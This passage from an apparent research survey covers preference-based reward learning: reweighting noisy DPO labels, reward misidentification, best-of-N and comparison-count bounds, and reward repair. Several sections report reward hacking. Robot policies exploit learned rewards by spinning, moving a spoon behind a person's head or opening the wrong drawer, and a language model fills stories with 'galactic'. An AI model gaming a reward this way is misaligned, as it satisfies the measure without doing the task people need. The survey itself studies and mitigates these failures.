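In the practical version, a small network computes each comparison's weight from u and the sum of the two answers' rewards, instead of the method learning a separate weight for each comparison. The weight is usually low when the model disagrees with the label. Training this network requires the same dot product as CAIL's hypergradient. The method approximates it by moving the model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the outer gradient and measuring how each comparison's loss changes, which avoids second derivatives.

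### Doing without the clean set

Clean comparisons are expensive, so Qu and colleagues also propose an outer loss that needs none. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. If the model is at least 60% confident about which answer is better for the original prompt, that choice becomes the label for the reworded prompt. The network then learns weights that make the model's preferences consistent across the two versions of the prompt.

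They checked this signal with a model trained on unflipped labels. On a task of summarizing forum posts, 71% of the comparisons passed the confidence test, and the model chose correctly in 83% of these. On a dialogue task, the figures were 56% and 76%. A model trained on noisy labels would probably choose less accurately. A model that is consistently wrong would still have a low consistency loss.

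For the main experiments, the team flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the same noisy labels. The table shows each method's lead, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The version with a clean set used 256 comparisons for summaries and 512 for dialogue. The fixed rule sets each weight, without any learning, to the probability that the current model gives to the label.

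| Task | Labels flipped | Clean comparisons | Consistency, no clean set | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 41.4 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| Summaries | 30% | 52.4 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Summaries | 40% | 52.9 | 49.5 | 36.5 |
| Dialogue | 20% | 41.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Dialogue | 30% | 59.0 | 60.8 | 49.4 |
| Dialogue | 40% | 22.9 | 24.0 | 20.0 |

With 800 prompts, chance could move each lead by about five points, so most of the differences between the first two methods may be noise. All three weighting methods clearly beat ordinary DPO. Learning the weights clearly beat the fixed rule in only two of the six settings, summaries with 40% of labels flipped and dialogue with 30% flipped.

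The learned weights also separate correct labels from flipped ones less well as the noise rises. With the consistency loss and 20% of the summary labels flipped, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. For dialogue at 40%, they were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. Random flips may also be easier to filter out than other errors, since Li, Kethireddy and Das found that some errors that depend on the content are harder to remove.

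### Trusted sets of different sizes

| Work | Trusted set | Data to be weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 112,000 ordinary answers | 112,000 answers |
| Shi and colleagues | 25,000 answers checked by clinicians | 25,000 answers |
| Qu and colleagues, summaries | 256 comparisons | 92,858 comparisons |
| Qu and colleagues, dialogue | 512 comparisons | 152,124 comparisons |

None of these teams varied the size of the trusted set on a fixed task, so language models have no equivalent of CAIL's curve from two to 200 ranked runs. In the closest experiment, Shi and colleagues varied how often the final training drew on the trusted and selected answers instead of 50,000 unscreened ones. When they raised that share from none to half, the percentage of Llama's answers that were safe rose from 38% to 56%, and medical quality rose from 19.9 to 21.3. When they trained only on trusted and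 selected answers, 75% of Llama's answers were safe, but medical quality fell to 19.8.

The number of weights may matter as much as the size of the trusted set. SEAL has to set 112,000 weights, while the weighting network of Qu and colleagues applies one function to every comparison, so it is more plausible that 256 trusted comparisons can guide it. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a scheme with only one weight per data source. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) selects text for training a language model from scratch, using a small scoring model that can rate text that was not in its own training data. A model with 1 billion parameters reached a given performance 1.7 times as fast with the selected text as with the best earlier method.

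*Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses bilevel optimization to choose the safety data instead of the task data. It picks a single example from a pool built on 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories and uses that example to repair a fine-tuned model.

### Harms that the trusted set leaves out

A harm that the trusted set doesn't cover can go unnoticed, like the collision in the six-run example for CAIL. If the trusted answers are careful and polite but never mention doses, a careful, polite answer that recommends a dangerous dose could keep a high weight.

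SEAL made the model handle harmful requests better even though its trusted set was ordinary instruction data. The selector could rank the unsafe examples low without any information about harm, because they came from a different source and looked different. Its lowest-ranked examples included advice on training a dog to attack people, but also a harmless sentence about the headquarters of a university association.

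SEAL did little better than random selection when the fine-tuning data contained nothing openly harmful. Shen and colleagues tested this by using 49,900 trusted examples to select from 49,900 harmless ones. SEAL's average win rate over the three kinds of prompt was 51.5%, against 50.8% for random selection, and random selection did slightly better on harmful requests.

The medical results are also inconclusive. Shi and colleagues based their rules for safer answers on five kinds of risk, such as overconfident diagnosis and health misinformation, which they took from the same benchmark they used to measure safety. The benchmark therefore tests for the harms that the trusted set was written to prevent. It also consists of single questions in English, so it leaves out risks that build up over a longer consultation.

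## When the rankings are fitted and the policy still fails

Researchers usually check a reward learned from comparisons by testing it on comparisons it hasn't seen. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues found rewards that passed this check but still produced policies that failed, a problem they call reward misidentification. A common cause is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies success in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent trained on it can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

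### High accuracy, low success

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks, all simulated. One was Reacher, which Zhang and colleagues also used to test CAIL. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time to get runs of varying quality. A program compared every pair of runs by true return. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 runs gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 error-free comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward network to each set with the Bradley–Terry model and trained a policy on each learned reward for a million steps. They measured the reward networks' accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other runs.

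| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The extra comparisons helped a lot only on Feeding. On Reacher, success rose slightly but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

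With 52,326 comparisons, the learned rewards gave the failing policies higher totals than the successful ones on all three tasks (45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher), so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the test runs, the reward correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave a folded, spinning arm a higher score than either.

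HalfCheetah, the running task, was a partial exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward network received as an input. With the largest set of comparisons, the good policy scored well above the policy trained on the learned reward, even when both were scored by that reward, so the team attributes the trained policy's poor performance to its training.

### What the comparisons leave open

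Let r be a reward that fits every comparison, and let f be any function that is zero on every state-action pair in the ranked runs. Then r + f gives each ranked run the same total as r, so it fits the comparisons equally well, whatever values f takes elsewhere. Reinforcement learning searches for high total reward, so it moves the policy towards state-action pairs where the learned reward is wrongly high.

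In practice, a network extends the patterns it found in the ranked runs to situations those runs didn't cover. Nearly all the Feeding runs approached the mouth from the front. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in either direction. A reward that rises steadily from the front of the face to the back of the head orders all the positions in front of the face correctly, but it scores a spoon behind the head above one at the mouth. The learned reward had this fault, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

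In the Reacher data, faster movement was weakly correlated with higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the learned reward is 0.95 × closeness to the target + 0.05 × speed, and both features ranged from 0 to 1 in the recordings. No recorded state scores more than 1, but an arm that ignores the target and spins at 40 times the highest recorded speed scores 2 from speed alone.

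The same mechanism may explain T-REX's failures on Hero and Pong, and it fits PAIL's finding that a learned reward was much less accurate away from the demonstrations.

### Which causes mattered most

Tien and colleagues varied the inputs, the labels and the network separately. They didn't put the effects on a common scale, and the most damaging factor differed by task.

**Missing information.** The largest reported drop came from hiding the food from the reward network in Feeding. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the network learned to reward bringing the spoon to the mouth, whether or not the food stayed on it. A policy that also couldn't see the food but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The policy could therefore do without this information, but the reward network could not. (The main experiment also included the food and reached only 60%, so results on this task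 vary considerably with the set-up.)

On Reacher, the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the arm's speed accompany success but don't directly affect the true reward. Removing them improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing such features didn't help on Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

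The policy still failed at Itch Scratching with complete information, no irrelevant features, perfect labels, more data and a larger network. A scratch depends on several features at once, because it counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. Performance rose sharply once the team gave the network an extra input recording whether a scratch had occurred.

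**Wrong labels.** A simulated judge that made errors at the rates given by the Bradley–Terry formula mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the policies did much worse, and adding more comparisons with the same error rate appeared to make them worse still. T-REX on Hopper tolerated about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, so tolerance for errors on one task does not reliably predict tolerance on another.

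**Network size** had the least consistent effect. Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily as the network grew. In one comparison, the team measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, where 0 means they are equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the kind of states used to learn it (0.21 against 0.23), but further away on the states the policy visited (0.71 against 0.60).

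With few comparisons, the choice of inputs therefore probably matters more than the choice of network. An input that the true reward doesn't depend on gives the model another wrong way to fit the rankings. If that wrong fit puts the runs in the same order as the true reward, no number of comparisons among those runs will reveal the error.

### Rising success can hide the fault

The policies in these tests failed so badly that anyone watching would notice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a less visible failure when they trained a robot policy on Robometer, the general reward model that Luu and colleagues also tested. The robot had to open the middle of several drawers. At first it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

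| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. This weakness was hard to see in the overall figure because most failures involved little progress and were easy to score low.

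The fault also appeared on a real robot. In 120 trials per condition, the original policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer rewards and 10.0% for those trained with true completion as the reward. Success rose under both rewards.

*Position* (2026) reports a similar weakness in three reward models for robots. The models ranked pick-and-place attempts the same way people did in 72% to 77% of pairs, but they overvalued signs of progress that merely accompany success.

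### When the ranking only weights the data

None of these studies ran Tien and colleagues' tests on CAIL or PAIL, so judging how far the results apply to weighted demonstrations requires some inference.

Part of the danger should be smaller for a learner that only copies weighted demonstrations, because it has no example of feeding the back of someone's head. In CAIL and PAIL, the discriminator also helps keep the policy near the demonstrations. On Reacher, CAIL got a return of −8.0 with one comparison, which is better than the −13.3 that Tien and colleagues got with 780, although CAIL also had 200 demonstrations to imitate, some from an expert.

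Weighting can still make a bad habit more common if the highly ranked runs share it. Luo and colleagues derive when this happens. If training maximizes reward with a penalty for departing from the original policy, the best new policy reweights the original policy's runs by PAIL's formula, with β as the strength of the penalty. When β is large, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs, even if good behaviour scores higher.

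Suppose PAIL's formula weighted the original drawer policy's runs by their Robometer scores, with β set to 0.3 and each run given the average score for its type.

| Outcome | Average score | Share of runs | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 38% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 28% |
| Other failures | 0.18 | 69% | 33% |

The shares of runs that open the right drawer and runs that open the wrong one would both roughly double, so a learner that imitated the weighted runs would succeed more often but also open the wrong drawer more often.

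The closest test of this prediction comes from a version of the experiment in which Luo and colleagues froze the policy, which generates actions from random noise. Training could change only which of 24 fixed noise sequences the policy used, so the robot was limited to behaviour the original policy could already produce. Even so, 11 of 20 training runs made the robot act on the wrong object more often. Across 26 settings, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in these failures. In the two runs where training concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, acting on the wrong drawer became the dominant failure and success fell.

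Using a learned reward to choose among answers that a language model has already written can also go wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing from more answers can lower the true quality of the one selected. The effect was stronger with noisy labels and more apparent when the reward model had less training data.

Imitation can also suffer from causal confusion without a learned reward. The robot that knocked a book off a shelf because it associated a white background with horizontal pulls was trained by plain cloning. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that horizontal and vertical pulls were equally common in the robot's training data, so balancing the number of demonstrations of each would not have prevented the error.

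The worked example for CAIL, in which an unranked run gained weight despite its collision, shows how a shared fault could spread, but it is arithmetic, not an experiment. Luo and colleagues apply a check to rewards that would be easy to adapt. They run the original policy 120 to 512 times, label the failures of interest, and test whether those failures score above the runs they could replace. The check's prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven it was made before training. With weighted demonstrations, one could label the runs that contain a suspected fault and see whether their average weight is above 1, though this only finds faults that someone thinks to look for.

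### Do more comparisons fix it?

Collecting new comparisons after the bad behaviour appears does not always correct it. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons kept their policies from exploiting the reward, but Tien and colleagues had less success. After training a policy, they sampled ten of its runs, compared them with one another and with the earlier runs, and continued training the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, accuracy on new comparisons was still high and the policy was still poor. Penalizing the policy for leaving the states in the ranked runs also failed, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier, trained in advance, that set the penalty.

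In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same colour during training. On the picking task, a model that received the cubes' sizes and colours as numbers chose correctly in 98% of new pairs, but in only 54% after the team swapped the colours. A model that learned from images fell from 83% to 17%, which is worse than guessing, so it was mostly following colour.

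They then trained one model on two tasks and increased the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. With the colours swapped, accuracy rose from 57% to 69% on picking and from 67% to 77% on placing. When each comparison came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger", accuracy rose from 73% to 91% on picking and from 75% to 92% on placing. Their method converts the reason into a direction in the network's internal description of a run. It then trains the network so that differences along that direction explain the judge's choice and the rest of the reward is the same for both runs. With reasons on only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking was still 78%. A program supplied these reasons, so we don't yet know how well the method works with the vaguer ones people would give.

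In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write stories using a reward learned from human preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8, by which point almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the bad patterns they had found didn't stop the problem. Their own method worked better, with a final score of 60.5. Every five training steps, another language model looks for patterns that the reward seems to favour wrongly and writes penalties for them.

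### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) make a better case for targeted comparisons in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), learns a correction to add to a flawed, human-written reward. It also needs a reference policy, which can be mediocre.

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
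2. Sample k runs from this policy and k from the reference policy, and compare each run in one group with each run in the other.
3. Fit the correction to all the comparisons so far, and repeat.

The loss for the correction has three parts. The first is a Bradley–Terry loss that makes the corrected reward agree with the judge. The second keeps the correction near zero on both runs when the hand-written reward already ordered the pair correctly. The third keeps the correction near zero on the preferred run when the order was wrong, so the method mostly lowers the reward of the rejected run instead of raising that of the preferred run.

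The following example shows why this matters. The reference policy always takes route B.

| Route | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

The first policy takes A, and the judge prefers B. PBRR lowers A's reward below 2, so the next policy takes D, the best route. An ordinary comparison loss could instead raise B's reward above 10, and the policy would keep taking B. But PBRR can also stop too early. If C's true reward were 20, the judge would still prefer D to B, the hand-written reward would rank them the same way, and the policy would never try C.

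Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with rewards known to cause trouble.

| Task | What the policy does under the hand-written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Goes to a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Blocks the on-ramp to keep the highway fast | 361 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Cuts costs at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
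| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |

A program generated the comparisons from the true return, with errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model. After two rounds (722 comparisons on the first two tasks, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for lockdowns), PBRR's policies did substantially better than every other method's on three tasks. On traffic, they matched a method that learned its reward from scratch. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks.

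Learning from scratch produced causal confusion on the tomato task. Runs that visited more tomato squares ranked higher, so after 1,800 comparisons the model rewarded standing on a tomato square. The agent stayed on one square, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each.

Both the loss and the comparisons with the reference policy contributed to PBRR's performance. With an ordinary comparison loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower on all four tasks. Other repair methods that used PBRR's loss matched its efficiency only on the traffic task. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well, so the reference policy mainly needs to show different behaviour.

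These are still large numbers of judgements, although the 361 comparisons in a round involve only 38 runs, which a judge could rank directly. The method also relies on the hand-written reward to narrow down the possibilities. When the team replaced it with a random network on the tomato task, PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance. Noisier labels, which cut accuracy on a typical pair from 90% to 75%, also worsened results on that task. On the insulin task, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than in the repair rounds eventually made the policy worse, so a repaired reward may be reliable only for about as much optimization as the judge has checked.

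## How many comparisons are enough, and what they can guarantee

The number of comparisons a learner needs varies widely across experiments. One was enough for CAIL on Reacher, PAIL's gains levelled off at 20, and Tien and colleagues saw policies fail even with 52,326. Theory explains some of this variation and also limits what we can conclude from a small ranking that seems to have worked.

### Cutting down the possible rewards

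The most optimistic estimate comes from the paper that introduced D-REX. Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as progress and wasted energy, so learning the reward means finding the weights. When a judge ranks run A above run B, the comparison rules out every set of weights that gives B the higher total. A comparison in a random direction rules out half of all possible weights. If each further comparison halves what remains, removing x% of the possible weights takes

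k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons. Seven are enough to remove 99%, and ten remove 99.9%.

The proof assumes that all wrong weights are equally easy to rule out, which is a poor approximation when there are few features. With two features, only the direction of the weights on a circle affects the order of the runs. A random comparison rules out a wrong direction with probability equal to its angle from the true one divided by 180°, so a direction 90° away is ruled out half the time and one 18° away a tenth of the time. On average, k comparisons leave 1/(k + 1) of the possible directions. Seven comparisons therefore leave 12.5%, compared with 0.8% if each one halved the set, and removing 99% takes 99 comparisons. With dozens of features, most wrong directions are close to 90° from the true one, so halving is a better estimate for the first few comparisons.

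Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can collect random comparisons of this kind in practice. One problem is that real comparisons overlap. T-REX used a ranking of twelve runs, which gives 66 comparisons, but 55 of them follow from the 11 between neighbours in the ranking.

Real comparisons also leave some directions in the space of reward weights unconstrained. If none of the ranked runs contains a collision, the weight on collisions has no effect on any comparison. Each remaining reward function that penalizes collisions then has a counterpart that favours them by the same amount and fits the comparisons equally well. Exactly half of the remaining reward functions therefore favour collisions, however many comparisons the judge makes, even if those comparisons rule out 99.9% of the possible reward functions.

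### A counting bound

Counting candidates gives a more direct estimate of how many comparisons a learner needs to choose correctly. Suppose the learner chooses among 1,000 candidate weightings of the demonstrations, each of which produces a model that orders pairs of runs. One candidate orders every pair correctly, and each of the others gets half of all pairs wrong. An error-free judge compares n random pairs, each with two new runs.

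A wrong candidate ranks all n pairs correctly by luck with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance that at least one of the 999 wrong candidates does so is at most 999/2ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 15.

If the judge makes mistakes, even the right candidate will disagree with some labels, so the learner picks the candidate that agrees with the most. Let p be the probability that a label is wrong. The right candidate gains a point on a given rival with probability (1 − p)/2 per pair and loses one with probability p/2. By a standard result, the Chernoff bound, the rival finishes level or ahead with probability at most (1/2 + √(p(1 − p)))ⁿ. Multiplying by 999 and setting the result to 5% gives

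n = ln(999/0.05) / −ln(1/2 + √(p(1 − p))).

| Wrong labels | Comparisons for 1,000 candidates | Comparisons for 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 25 |
| 10% | 45 | 76 |
| 15% | 65 | 109 |
| 37% | 571 | 970 |

For scale, T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs on Hopper, and the crowd workers got 37% wrong on Beam Rider.

A thousand times as many candidates takes less than twice as many comparisons, so the number of candidates matters much less than the noise. Nearly correct candidates also take more comparisons to rule out. If each wrong candidate misorders only 5% of pairs, the learner needs 194 perfect comparisons instead of 15. Each pair must also use new runs, so 15 pairs take 30 runs. CAIL's ten ranked runs yield only five pairs with no run in common.

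CAIL chooses from a very large set of candidates. On Ant, it sets about 200,000 weights using 45 comparisons, or more than 4,000 weights per comparison. Even if each of Reacher's 10,000 weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and the bound would require about 10,000 perfect comparisons. Yet on Reacher, one comparison did about as well as 19,900.

A judge's answer to one comparison can decide between only two options, so something else must narrow the choice first. In CAIL, the network narrows it, because steps whose gradients align gain or lose weight together. The number of comparisons a task needs therefore depends less on the number of weights than on how many kinds of behaviour the network separates and whether those kinds match the difference between good and bad behaviour. If there were five kinds of demonstration and the learner only had to keep or discard each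 kind, there would be 32 candidates, and the bound would drop to ten comparisons.

### Wide gaps and connected comparisons

Some comparisons are more useful than others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that determine how quickly a Bradley–Terry model learns the right order.

The first is the size of the gap between the true scores. A learned model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap, so a rough estimate is enough when the gap is wide. In a simulation, the researchers spread the true scores out evenly without changing their order. A network then learned the order more accurately, especially when it had few comparisons, and it improved most on the pairs that had been closest together.

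The second property is how well the comparisons connect the runs. If a judge compares A with B and C with D, adding 100 to the scores of both C and D changes neither comparison, so we can't tell from the data which pair is better. One comparison between B and C would link the pairs. For any two reward functions, Pukdee and colleagues divide the average squared disagreement about the score gaps between compared runs by the variance of the disagreement over the test cases. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of reward functions, and the bound on the learner's squared error is inversely proportional to it.

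The choice of pairs can matter a lot. With ten runs and nine comparisons, a judge could compare each run with the next best, or compare one run with all the others. The second design has about ten times the algebraic connectivity of the first, and it suits a judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The first is better for a judge who never errs, because it gives the complete order, while the second shows only which runs beat the shared one.

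Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four language-model datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, one of the four. Two datasets that focus on safety had wide learned gaps but poor connectivity to the test cases, and their models ranked 74% to 75% of the test pairs correctly. A third, SHP, had narrower gaps but much better connectivity, and its model ranked 78% correctly. UltraFeedback's own training data had the widest gaps and good connectivity, and its model ranked 82% correctly.

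A judge with little time can widen the learned reward gaps by picking the best of several runs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the case where the judge picks the best of N candidates and the learner pairs it with a randomly drawn one. With many possible candidates, the learned reward gap between two of them is approximately (N − 1) × log(F₁/F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are their percentile ranks. For candidates at the 90th and 50th percentiles, raising N from 2 to 8 increases the gap from 0.59 to 4.1 and the Bradley–Terry probability of ranking them correctly from 64% to 98%.

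The drawback of a large N is that middling candidates rarely win, so the data contain few comparisons among them and connectivity falls. The researchers recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful. When the candidates are whole trajectories, a large N saves less effort than it seems to, because picking the best of eight runs requires watching all eight.

### Choosing the next question

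When comparisons can be collected during training, they can be chosen to cover what the learner is uncertain about. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed set of comparisons and adds new ones in rounds.

1. From the comparisons so far, calculate how probable each possible reward is, and do the same for the possible rules of the environment.
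2. Draw two rewards and two sets of rules at random according to these probabilities, and find the best policy for each combination.
3. Run both policies once, ask the judge which run is better, and update the probabilities.

If the two draws lead to the same behaviour, the remaining uncertainty probably makes little difference to the policy, but if the behaviours differ, the judge's answer can help determine what the policy should do.

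Two numbers describe the judge, one for how consistently the judge answers and one for how closely the judge's idea of the task matches the true reward. If that idea is wrong, a more consistent judge teaches the wrong reward more efficiently. The proven upper bound on the final policy's shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√K over K rounds, and good initial comparisons lower it.

The limit on the shortfall is too loose to use for planning. In a small world with ten states, four actions and runs of 20 steps, no return can exceed 20. If the initial comparisons have a 90% chance of giving a policy whose return is within 1 of the best, the limit is still about 46 after 1,000 further comparisons, more than twice the largest possible return.

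### Judges who notice only large differences

*Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where a judge can tell an expert's run from a poor one but can't rank two expert runs or two poor ones. The judge sees random pairs and puts the better run of each in one pool and the worse run in another, or splits the pair at random when unsure. If a share α of the demonstrations came from the expert, expert runs make up 2α − α² of the better pool and α² of the worse pool. When α is 10%, those shares are 19% and 1%, so even the better pool is mostly poor data.

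Their method, COMPILER, recovers the expert's behaviour by subtraction:

expert = (1 + α)/(2α) × better pool − (1 − α)/(2α) × worse pool.

When α is 10%, this is 5.5 times the better pool minus 4.5 times the worse pool. The share of expert runs comes to 5.5 × 19% − 4.5 × 1% = 100%, and the poor runs cancel out. The large multipliers magnify sampling error, so a small expert share makes the problem harder.

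Training directly on a negative quantity tends to cause overfitting, so COMPILER rearranges the equation. It mixes 18% of the policy's own behaviour with 82% of the worse pool and trains the policy until the mixture matches the better pool. To achieve this match, the policy has to reproduce the expert behaviour that the worse pool lacks. A second version, COMPILER-E, estimates α by training a classifier on the two pools and using it to calculate how much of the better pool could have come from the worse one.

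Cai and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated movement tasks with 100 demonstrations from one expert and two weaker policies. They filled the pools in the proportions that 100 judged pairs would give. When α is 10%, only 18 of those pairs would match an expert run with a poor one. They supplied CAIL with labels for 5% of the trajectories and trained AIRL on the better pool alone. The table shows average returns.

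| Task | AIRL, 10% expert | CAIL, 10% | COMPILER-E, 10% | AIRL, 50% expert | CAIL, 50% | COMPILER-E, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 767 | 729 | 893 | 949 | 1,024 | 1,171 |
| Hopper | 1,689 | 1,663 | 3,305 | 2,930 | 3,613 | 3,340 |
| Swimmer | 32 | 50 | 90 | 95 | 102 | 102 |
| Walker2d | 2,004 | 2,024 | 3,365 | 3,009 | 3,164 | 3,650 |

With 50% expert data, CAIL beat AIRL on every task and performed about as well as COMPILER-E on two. With 10%, it did little better than AIRL except on Swimmer. Cai and colleagues suggest that when experts are rare, the labelled runs may all be poor. This is plausible because, if they picked five of the 100 runs at random, there was a 58% chance that none came from the expert. In that case, the ranking could only favour the better of the two weaker policies.

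COMPILER-E's lead at 10% isn't entirely due to its use of vague feedback. It is built on GAIL, and plain GAIL trained on the better pool scored 2,890 on Hopper and 2,884 on Walker2d, well above AIRL and CAIL. COMPILER-E also received far more judgements than CAIL. Pan and colleagues consider their own setting, which has no comparison labels, harder than this one.

Judges can also decline to choose because two runs are good in different ways, such as a fast drive that takes risks and a slow one that doesn't. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows "incomparable" as an answer, which most methods would discard. Its model gives each run a separate score for each objective, and "incomparable" becomes more probable when each run scores higher than the other on some objectives. But the loss can't be convex under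 the paper's conditions, so training may settle on a poor solution.

### What the ranked runs have to cover

A policy trained on a learned reward will visit states in different proportions from the runs that the judge compared. Many earlier guarantees required every complete run the new policy might produce to be reasonably likely in the compared data. In a task with two actions at each of 20 steps, a random policy produces any given action sequence about once in a million runs, so this requirement is impractical.

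Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that covering the individual state-action pairs is enough. If the state in that task depends only on the step number, a policy that always picks the first action visits each pair twice as often as the random policy does, so the coverage factor is 2 instead of a million. For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the error in the predicted difference between two policies' returns is at most a constant times

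H^(3/2) × V × e^(2V) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, V the largest possible return, C the coverage factor, N the number of candidates, δ the accepted chance of failure, and n the number of comparisons.

The e^(2V) term makes the required number of comparisons grow quickly with V. Doubling V from 1 to 2 multiplies that number by about 220. When two runs are far apart in quality, nearly every judge gives the same answer, so the answers show the order but almost nothing about the size of the gap. Wide gaps therefore help a learner that needs only the order, as in Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, but hurt one that needs accurate returns.

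This formula is also impractical for planning how many comparisons to collect. With 50 steps, returns of at most 1, a coverage factor C of 2, 1,000 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 14 billion comparisons, even with the constant set to 1. The formula is more useful for showing why coverage matters. If the policy visits a state-action pair that the compared data could never contain, C becomes infinite and the guarantee disappears, however many comparisons are collected. Methods that keep the policy close to the demonstrations, such as CAIL and PAIL, should keep C smaller, although the CAIL and PAIL papers don't prove a bound of this kind.

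The D-REX paper gives a condition for outperforming the demonstrators. With a discount factor γ, their shortfall from the best possible return must exceed 2e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest reward error in any state, plus a term for imperfect policy training. If γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01, the first term is 2. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrators are poor. But it has the same weakness, because e also covers states that no ranked run visits, and comparisons can't limit the error there.

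### Testing on comparisons held back from training

A direct check is to keep some comparisons out of training and count how many the model gets right. A perfect score on a small test still leaves a lot of doubt about the true error rate. If that rate is q, the model gets all n independent comparisons right with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the largest q that gives a perfect score at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

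| Comparisons, all correct | Error rate could still be (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures hold only if the comparisons are independent, and comparisons from a single ranking are not. Testing 60 independent comparisons takes 120 runs, more than most of the ranked sets in these experiments contain. Wrong labels also matter, because if the judge errs 10% of the time, even a perfect model has only a 0.2% chance of matching all 60 answers.

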